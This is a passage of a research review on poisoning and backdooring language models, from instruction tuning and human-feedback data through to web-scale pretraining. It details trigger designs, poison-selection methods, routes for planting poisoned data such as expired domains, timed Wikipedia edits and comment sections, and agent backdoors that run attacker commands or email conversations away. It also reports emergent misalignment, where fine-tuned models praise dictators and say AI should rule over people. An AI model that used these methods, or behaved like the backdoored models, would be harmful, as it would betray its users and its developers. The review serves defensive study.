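In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested a backdoor meant to make a model classify any text that mentions "James Bond" as positive. They trained Tk-Instruct, a family of open models with up to 11 billion weights, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, with 100 poisoned examples spread over five of them. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 other datasets. The version with 3 billion weights labelled 92.8% of these as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary texts stayed the same.

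In that experiment the poisoned labels were plainly wrong: a hostile sentence about Bond came with the label "positive". Anyone checking the labels could have noticed. So Wan and colleagues also tried an attack in which every label is correct. To choose the examples, they started from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. If the trigger occurs x_T times in a text labelled positive, and the whole text has a score of s, the update to the trigger's weight is proportional to

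x_T / (1 + eˢ).

The score s is low when the classifier predicts that the text is negative. The best poison is therefore a text that repeats the trigger and is positive but doesn't look it. The researchers ranked candidates by the number of times the trigger occurs minus the probability that a language model gives to "positive", with both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The top-ranked texts were mostly lukewarm praise, correctly labelled as positive, so a reviewer would have found nothing to correct. With 100 such examples the misclassification rate was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%.

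A program can also look for poison among the examples whose labels the model predicts poorly. Wan and colleagues trained a model for two passes over data containing wrongly labelled poison, then ranked all the examples by loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts each label. Throwing out the 6.3% with the highest loss removed half of the poison. A model trained on the rest misclassified 35.2% of the trigger texts, and its ordinary accuracy was 3% lower. The method depends on when the examples are ranked. After six passes, the model had learned the poison so well that removing half of it would have meant throwing out 53.2% of the data.

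Size alone does not determine how vulnerable a model is to poisoning. Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment, but the largest model was the most resistant in another, where the trigger was meant to spoil the model's output on any task.

### Backdoors in human ratings

Developers who write all the sample answers themselves may still rely on outsiders to compare answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered an annotator who writes harmful requests that end in a secret word and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The reward model r should then reverse its preferences when the trigger t follows a request x:

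r(x, harmless answer) > r(x, harmful answer), but
r(x + t, harmful answer) > r(x + t, harmless answer).

If reinforcement learning passes this on to the language model, the attacker gets a word that switches off refusals for any request and doesn't need to search for a jailbreak.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the annotator by adding a trigger to some conversations in a public Anthropic dataset and swapping their preferred and rejected answers. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, reduced the reward model's accuracy on requests with the trigger from 75% to 44%, which is worse than guessing. On requests without the trigger, the model remained as accurate as before, even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

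The language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. For models with up to 13 billion weights, the attacker needed to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes, so the model has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can score it highly. Even the 5% figure depends on an assumption favourable to the attacker, that the developer reuses the annotators' requests, including the triggers, for reinforcement learning.

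A second reader would probably notice these examples, since each contains an odd word and an indefensible choice. But in the dataset Rando and Tramèr used, the person who wrote each request also rated the answers, and preference datasets are too large for anyone to reread casually.

### Number or share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of an attack depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. An attacker may therefore not need to control a share as large as five per cent, and training on more clean data gives developers little protection.

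For the fine-tuning experiments they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary instructions and harmful questions. Half of the harmful questions came with refusals, and the other half ended in a trigger of three Latin-sounding words and came with harmful answers. The researchers scored the result in three ways:

- The attack success rate is the share of harmful questions with the trigger that the model answers.
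- Clean accuracy is the share of harmful questions without the trigger that it refuses.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share that it refuses when the question ends in a phrase that resembles the trigger but is not the same.

The near-miss test shows how precise the backdoor is. A backdoor triggered by any strange phrase would be easier to find, since users would hit it by accident and testers could find it with rough guesses. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, scored 96% for attack success, 100% for clean accuracy and 93% for near-trigger accuracy, so a tester who guessed nearly the right words would usually have seen a refusal.

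Souly and colleagues then increased the total amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate hardly changed. They fitted the formula

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an attacker who wants a success rate of 50% needs about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so it is better to read it as a summary of their runs than as a law.

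The researchers repeated the harmful-question experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, and also gave the model a backdoor that made it answer in German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the German backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

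This may be because clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to counter the effect of the poisoned ones. But the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, it fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by a factor of 16. The order of the data also mattered. Poisoned examples worked best when scattered through the dataset. When they all came first, training on many clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

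Someone who screens data by reading a sample can easily miss a small number of poisoned examples. If 90 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads a random 1% will see 0.9 of them on average, and has about a 40% chance of seeing none.

### A trigger that isn't in the words

Every trigger so far was a piece of text. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input instead. A language model needs the order of tokens to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so it receives information about each token's position, and therefore about the input's length. The poisoned examples are ordinary texts that exceed a chosen length, paired with the answer the attacker wants.

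In a task that sorted news articles by topic, 90 poisoned examples made the model give the attacker's label to about 91% of long inputs on average. A clean model gives that label to about 25%, because it is correct for some articles. The attack worked on four families of open models with 4 to 7 billion weights, and on versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion weights.

Wen and colleagues checked that the model was using position. They took a backdoored model with a threshold of 90 tokens and gave it articles of only 30 to 60 tokens, changing the position numbers but not the words. Adding 80 to every position left the share of articles that received the attacker's label at 24.2%. Multiplying the positions by two raised it to 81.7%, and multiplying by three raised it to 100%. The distance between tokens apparently activates the backdoor, since it increases when the positions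 are multiplied but not when they all shift by the same amount.

In a second version, long inputs made the model reveal its system prompt, which companies often want to keep secret. The poisoned examples used ten common system prompts, but the model also revealed ones it had never seen. The threshold was 64 tokens, but 15% of attempts succeeded at 60 tokens, and all of them succeeded at 67. By the near-miss test, this backdoor is less precise than one triggered by three exact words.

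The third version needs no accomplice, because a conversation eventually crosses the threshold as it grows. The model then issues a command to email the conversation to the attacker. It did this in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens and 75% of those above 700, though only 32 were that long. Wen and colleagues call it a proof of concept because whether the email is sent depends on the software around the model.

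They also trained the model that reveals its system prompt further on the unrelated news task. It still revealed the prompt in roughly 40% of attempts, and it sorted news as well as a clean model did. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports this figure together with the 90 examples, but the two come from different experiments, and nobody has shown that a backdoor planted with 90 examples survives retraining at that rate. Retraining aimed at the planted behaviour can work better, but it requires knowing what the backdoor does. Souly and colleagues used 100 German questions answered in English to bring the success rate of their German backdoor below 30%.

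A filter that looks for odd words finds little to remove when the trigger is the input's length. Wen and colleagues tried one called ONION, which deletes improbable tokens, and the attack still worked on 90.5% of inputs at the filter's most aggressive setting. It failed on the rest only because the deletions had made them shorter. But someone who suspects a length trigger can test for it by making the same request at different lengths. The poisoned training examples also contain wrong labels or answers that recite the system prompt, so a reviewer who checks the answers would have a fair chance of catching them, even without knowing the trigger.

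### When narrow training changes the whole model

The attacks described so far mostly teach the behaviour that the attacker wants to see later, but fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do with unlimited power. On eight questions chosen for the main test, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, with the model praising dictators, giving dangerous advice or recommending that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave practically no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. It was weaker but still present on a wider set of questions that they had fixed in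 advance, where the rate was about 6%.

Two controls narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, which rules out programming data alone. Models trained on the same flawed code also did not become misaligned when the user's request in each example was changed to ask for flawed code for a computer security class. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that is answering. Betley and colleagues also combined the effect with a backdoor by using flawed code only in examples that contained a trigger, and the model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

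An affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its summary of this work. The usual test with a list of such requests could therefore miss the effect.

Others have repeated the experiment with mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that training on insecure code made GPT-4o worse on all six benchmarks, most of all on deception (by 23.1 percentage points). It also cites an earlier study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. In its own tests on four model families, with 4 to 671 billion weights, models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the original data and questions on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and alignment fell in all four.

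Code isn't necessary either. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports had the same effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A very small change to the weights was enough. Normally a layer of the network multiplies its incoming activations h by a large matrix W. The researchers left W alone and trained only two vectors, a and b, so that the layer's output became

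Wh + (a·h)b.

The added part always points along b, and the input determines only how strongly. If a change this simple can make a model broadly misaligned, much of the effect may come from strengthening one general tendency the model already had. That would explain why fine-tuning on advice about money can affect a model's answers about power.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer some support for this. They compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the shifts on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts overlapped moderately or strongly. Activations from before the fine-tuning also partly predicted which questions would later get bad answers. They tried different learning schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad damage, but found no strong example. Such models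 may still exist, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions work that avoids the damage by penalising changes in the model's other behaviour during training.

A reviewer who checks each example could find the flawed code or the bad medical advice, but would have difficulty judging how much it matters. They might reasonably take insecure code for sloppy work and expect the trained model to program badly, but not to express a desire for power. A filter that looks only at the answers can't separate the harmful dataset from the harmless one, in which users request the code for a security class, because both contain the same answers.

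### Traits that travel through meaningless data

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case in which reading the training data does not reveal what a model will learn from it. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

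Worse traits also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, the student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Students of ordinary teachers gave misaligned answers to fewer than 1% of the questions.

The trait generally failed to pass between models of different origin, because the signal in the numbers depended on the student sharing the teacher's starting weights. This is evidence against a hidden code in the numbers, since any capable model should have been able to learn from one.

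A short calculation shows why. Let the student have the original weights θ, and let the teacher have θ + εd, where d is the direction in which its weights have changed and ε is small. For some input, let J be the table of rates at which each output of the network changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηεJᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

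d · (ηεJᵀJd) = ηε|Jd|²,

which can't be negative. So whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher on it never moves the student away from the direction in which the teacher had changed, and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, but it too covers only a single small step and doesn't say how much of a trait will come across.

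Later that year, Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Excluding those tokens from training largely stopped the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts did too in many cases. The effect is fragile, and an outside attacker would need access to a model with the same origin as the target. Developers often have such a model, because they train new models on the outputs of related older ones. To guard against the transfer, they would have to record which model produced each piece of data, since the data itself can pass every inspection.

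## Poisoned pretraining data: how text on the public web can plant a backdoor

An attacker can corrupt fine-tuning data only if the developer accepts their examples, as it might from a customer or contractor. Pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. But a published page may never enter a training set, and one that does is a tiny part of the data. Any backdoor the model learns from it must also survive post-training, because few people use a base model directly. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately.

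### Changing what a web dataset contains

Hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could edit the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this.

One way to poison a dataset published as a list of web addresses is to buy expired domains on the list and change what developers download from them. Carlini and colleagues calculated how much of each of ten such image datasets an attacker could control by buying the cheapest suitable domains. $60 a year was enough for at least 0.01% of any one of them. Older lists were more exposed, but on the day one dataset of 747 million images came out, 0.1% of it was already for sale for less than $1,000. Collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year, and some domains had expired in that time.

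To find out whether anyone still downloads these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, logged the requests and answered them all with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In their simulated attack on a local copy of one dataset, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases.

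The other way concerns datasets that copy a site at regular intervals, and it matters more for language models. Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl the live site, so they train on copies that it publishes twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy keeps whatever an article contained at the moment of copying. Wikipedia copies its articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, which makes that moment predictable:

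t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀).

Here t₀ is when the current round of copying starts, t′₀ is when the previous round started, and t′ is when the article was copied in that previous round. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour. Since about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, many well-timed edits would still be there when the article was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers based these figures on edit logs and made no edits themselves. They concede that bans and limits on editing speed would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

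Both attacks have partial remedies. The publisher of a list can add a cryptographic hash for each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the datasets now have them. Discarding files that fail this check shrinks the dataset. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, mostly because site owners had resized or re-encoded the rest. Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators, which would raise the share of vandalism caught in time from about 50% to 90%. Neither remedy works for an ordinary crawl of the web, which has no trusted earlier version and no moderators. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the domain attack and found none.

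### From a comment section to the training set

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open pretraining dataset. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an outsider could reach these ordinary pages through their comment sections, and how much of the text would get past the filters that developers apply before training. They split the chance that an attempt succeeds into three factors:

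P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)
= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

The first factor comes from 181,857 pages in a recent crawl, of which 3.4% had a comment section. For the other two, Graf and colleagues took stored copies of such pages, replaced the real comments with poisoned ones and ran the copies through the Dolma 3 software. The program that extracts readable text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Simple rules about length and repetition then let through 28.8% of the pages, language filters let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of the pages that were left, so 5.5% passed all three stages. For pages with their original comments, the figure was only slightly higher, at 7.2%. The planted text made little difference, evidently because the filters assessed each page as a whole.

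At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower rate and give a range of 100,000 to a million pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,000 comments. Many sites require an account, though, and in a larger count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments had a form open to anybody. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters, because the researchers tested posting only on copies of the software on their own machines. It is based on one open set of dataset filters, whereas companies keep theirs secret. The true rate for a commercial model could easily be several times higher or lower.

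Online advertising also lets strangers put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in the crawl. Browsers load adverts only after the page itself, and the crawler doesn't wait for them.

The wording also matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, 65.3% of planted claims that one brand is better than another survived. A meaningless trigger word survived in only 6.7% of documents, and planted gibberish in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against backdoors with odd-looking triggers but poorly against propaganda.

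### One token in a thousand

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison in pretraining data still affects the finished chatbot. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is preference training without a separate reward model. The poisoned documents looked like chat transcripts in the formats of five other chatbots, because an attacker wouldn't know how the developer will mark the turns of a conversation.

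They tried to plant four behaviours, each in separate models:

- The model produces gibberish when it sees a trigger.
- It repeats its prompt, which may contain confidential instructions, when it sees a trigger.
- It complies with harmful requests when they contain a trigger.
- It prefers one product to another, or believes a false fact, without any trigger.

All except the third survived post-training. For gibberish, the measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty per token:

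perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)).

Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity, computed from a second, clean model's token probabilities, was above 100. An answer has a perplexity of 100 if every token has a probability of 1%. Up to 100% of a poisoned chatbot's answers were gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger, but its other answers were indistinguishable from those of a clean chatbot. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

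The failed jailbreak backdoor still had some effect. In one example from the model with 7 billion weights, a harmful request with the trigger produced incoherent text instead of the help the attacker wanted. One plausible reason for the difference is that safety training works directly against harmful answers, while ordinary post-training data doesn't address gibberish after a rare string.

Zhang and colleagues used "survived" for any measurable difference from a clean model, which is a weak standard. Graf and colleagues later planted brand preferences in smaller models and measured how much remained after supervised fine-tuning. In a base model with 1.3 billion weights, 0.1% poisoned data raised the rate at which the model preferred the attacker's brand by 19.0 percentage points. After fine-tuning, 2.6 points remained. In a model with 65 million weights, the increase fell from 18.6 points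 to 7.4, so the larger model lost more of the preference in this experiment.

Poisoning 0.1% of a training set takes a billion tokens for every trillion in the set. If attackers needed a fixed share, poisoning would gradually become impractical as training sets grew.

### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, tested in their main experiment whether the same was true of pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions, and repeated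 every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of a real text, then the trigger, then several hundred tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 new texts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

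The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the perplexity had risen by more than 200. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the standard datasets this is.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
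| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, 0.1% of the training data would have been 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. That model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor appeared in both after a similar number of poisoned documents.

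Souly and colleagues also tested Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published its intermediate states. They resumed training from the halfway point and planted a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German. Whether 0.1% or 5% of the data was poisoned, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The timing of the poisoning also made little difference. Versions from a quarter of the way through training, the middle and the very end all learned the backdoor from four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, where a batch is the group of texts used for one update of the weights. Putting more poisoned examples into each batch made each example less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

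As in fine-tuning, the clean text may do little to counter the poison because it hardly ever contains the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. Neither point proves that the number of poisoned documents needed must stay near-constant, a pattern observed in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. If the pattern continues to hold, larger training sets help the attacker, who needs about the same number of documents and has more places to put them.

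### A backdoor in an agent

Making a chatbot produce gibberish is mostly a nuisance. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent issue the attacker's chosen command on its user's computer.

They trained three models with the open Qwen3 architecture, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used post-training on clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, which answers a request by writing a command for the computer to run. The post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, direct preference optimization (DPO) on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks with results a program could check. The attacker in this scenario knows nothing about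 any of these stages.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One is a string of unusual characters that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, as in a prompt injection. The other is any file path that contains the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to insert anything once the agent is in use.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is an invented chat transcript in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration is an ordinary-looking technical text, such as a changelog or forum answer, that states as fact that the trigger calls for the command. A language model wrote the documents on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles, so that they had only the connection between trigger and command in common.

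After post-training, the researchers gave each agent about 1,000 new prompts containing its trigger and sampled 32 answers to each. In the table, the first number is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the attacker's command, and the number in brackets is the share of all answers that contained it. Both are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger and kind of poison | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
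|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, declarations | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Rare string, declarations | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Ordinary string, demonstrations | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Rare string, demonstrations | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

The headline success rate of 92.7% counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries works. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair measure of the attacker's prospects, but the attack succeeds on a single request only 50.9% of the time.

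The two figures for the rare string also show that the backdoor works unevenly across prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, 1 − (1 − 0.018)³², or about 44% of prompts, would have produced it at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. Most prompts therefore never set off the backdoor in those tries, and the rest did so in about one answer out of six.

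Averaged over the runs, the backdoor with declarations worked better in larger models, but results varied widely between runs. For the ordinary string, the success rates of the three models with 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and the best of the smallest models reached 30.6%. The trend is fairly clear, but three model sizes are too few to extrapolate from.

More surprisingly, declarations did much better than demonstrations, even though demonstrations resemble the situation in which the agent is supposed to misbehave. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a habit of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite, while a declaration teaches it a supposed fact that nothing in post-training contradicts. They did not test this explanation separately. The result is unwelcome for anyone who filters training data, because transcripts with chat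 formatting are much easier to spot than a changelog with one false sentence.

The backdoor in the largest model persisted through post-training. With the ordinary string and declarations, its average success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed about the same after DPO (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). The first figure is low partly because a base model hasn't yet learned the chat format the researchers used for their questions.

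### Behaviour without the trigger

On 300 ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command after any stage of post-training. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from the tasks in the rare-string test, or replaced it with a harmless identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. Agents trained the same way without poison never issued it, even when the trigger was present.

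The poison didn't make the models noticeably worse at anything else. The poisoned base models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. A developer who checked only ability and ordinary behaviour would have found nothing wrong.

These controls are convincing for the rare string but incomplete for the ordinary one. The prompts for the ordinary string are requests to set up or configure machines, where the attacker's command could pass for a normal step. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded such requests from the rare-string test, so some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the type of request rather than the type of trigger. The controls also don't include the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it's unclear how much the backdoor depends on the name. Paths that had never appeared in the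 poison worked about as well as paths that had (92.0% against 92.2% after supervised fine-tuning). This rules out a memorised list, but not a backdoor that responds to many kinds of path.

### How much poison an attacker needs

In the main agent experiment, 0.1% of the data is about 500,000 documents, which seems hard to reconcile with the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts with the rare string, declarations and the largest model, training one model for each amount. The share of prompts on which the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries fell from 20.0% with the full amount to 0.8% with 50,000 documents, and was 1.4% with 2,500. With 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded in 0.07% of individual answers. The difference between 2,500 and 50,000 documents is probably chance, since 1.4% is only 14 prompts out of 1,000. With 250 documents, the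 attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes.

The results are consistent with each other. A near-constant number means that the poison needed for a given behaviour hardly grows with the training set, not that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour. Almost any string of unlikely tokens counts as gibberish, whereas the agent has to reproduce one particular command in answer to a request it has never seen. The agent's backdoor also had to last through three further stages of training. Souly and colleagues measured theirs at the end of pretraining, and further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor. Hu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues say they didn't show this and that their pretraining attacks did not persist when they tested it.

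The length of the documents may also account for part of the difference. In the agent study, 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of 100 billion tokens, so the average document had only about 200 tokens. Its 2,500 documents therefore contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. Neither study varied the length of the documents while keeping their number fixed, so it's not known whether length or number matters.

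It is also unknown whether a constant number of documents would be enough for the agent's backdoor. In single runs with the rare string, 50,000 documents produced a success rate of 0.6% in the smallest model (trained on 15 billion tokens), 20.8% in the middle one (40 billion) and 0.8% in the largest (100 billion). This pattern fits neither a constant number nor a constant share, and it may be due to chance, given how much repeated runs varied elsewhere.

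At the rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comment sections, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents, and more than 370 million to plant 500,000. The attack that produces gibberish is therefore the most plausible one for an outsider. The most dangerous result depends on far more poisoned documents than anyone has shown how to deliver through comments. An attacker could also publish his own pages, which the estimate doesn't cover.

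Commercial models are orders of magnitude larger than the agents in this study, and nobody has published such an experiment at their scale. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe in those models, because the average success rate with declarations grew with model size when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, however, fine-tuning removed more of the planted brand preferences from larger models, which suggests the opposite. Large companies also do far more post-training than 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. Many developers now add an intermediate stage of training on high-quality text, and its effect on poisoning is unknown.

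The planted behaviour was also simple, since the agent only had to reproduce a fixed string. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poison could make an agent adapt its command to the machine it is running on, respond only to a combination of circumstances, or insert a subtle flaw suited to each program it edits. Defenders can at least look for a fixed command. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the command before it can do damage, so software around the model can check commands before running them.

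### Poison that doesn't contain the behaviour

In all of these attacks, the trigger and the unwanted behaviour appear together somewhere in the training data. A developer who discovered the trigger could search for it and find the poison. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed that this isn't always so. They chose a secret prompt x and a secret response y, both made of random tokens, and kept the pair out of the training data. They then used an already trained model to compute the gradient that training on the pair would produce, and searched for other texts z that produce a similar one. The search maximises the cosine of the angle between the two gradients,

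cos(∇ log p(y | x), ∇ log p(z)),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The cosine is 1 if both point in the same direction. Training on z then pushes the weights in roughly the direction in which training on the secret would have pushed them.

Poison made this way worked on new models of the same design that started from different random weights, whereas the traits passed through lists of numbers generally needed a shared starting point. In models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough to leave a detectable trace of the secret.

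"Detectable" is a weaker standard here than in the other experiments. Bouaziz and colleagues checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, this happens by chance about once in 2,500 cases, so a few hits are strong statistical evidence, even if the model would seldom write out the response unprompted. The method suits its intended purpose of letting a dataset's owner prove that somebody trained a model on it. As an attack, it has the further drawback that the attacker must know the target's architecture and how it divides text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues also used secret responses of only one or five random tokens, and looked for them in base models, before any post-training.

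## Why further training does not reliably remove a planted behaviour

If a developer suspects that someone has poisoned a model's training data and tries to remove the planted behaviour with further training, the new data will rarely contain the trigger. The outcome therefore depends on how training on ordinary inputs affects the model's behaviour on inputs the training doesn't cover. The same is true of the extensive post-training that companies already do, much of which rewards safe behaviour.

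### Training without the trigger

Let q be the share of training examples that contain the trigger. The average loss then has two parts,

L(θ) = (1 − q) · L_ordinary(θ) + q · L_triggered(θ),

where L_ordinary is the average penalty on examples without the trigger and L_triggered the average penalty on examples with it. The gradient splits in the same way:

∇L = (1 − q) · ∇L_ordinary + q · ∇L_triggered.

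A backdoored model does badly on triggered examples, but when these are rare, correcting its behaviour on them hardly lowers the average training loss. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a triggered request a probability of only 0.1%, which means a loss of about 6.9 on that example. If the trigger occurs in one example out of a million, this adds about 0.000007 to the average loss. Often the training data contains no triggered examples at all. With a trigger this rare, a developer who trains on 100,000 examples has about a 90% chance of including none.

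Training on ordinary examples also does little to remove the planted behaviour if the model already handles them well, because their gradient is small. A clean model and a backdoored one can have the same loss on these examples, in which case the loss doesn't favour the clean one.

That leaves side effects, since an update on ordinary examples also changes weights that the triggered answers use. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximation for this. Let B be −log p(planted behaviour | triggered input), which is low when the backdoor is strong. One small step of clean training with learning rate η changes it to

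B(θ′) ≈ B(θ) − η ∇B · ∇L_ordinary.

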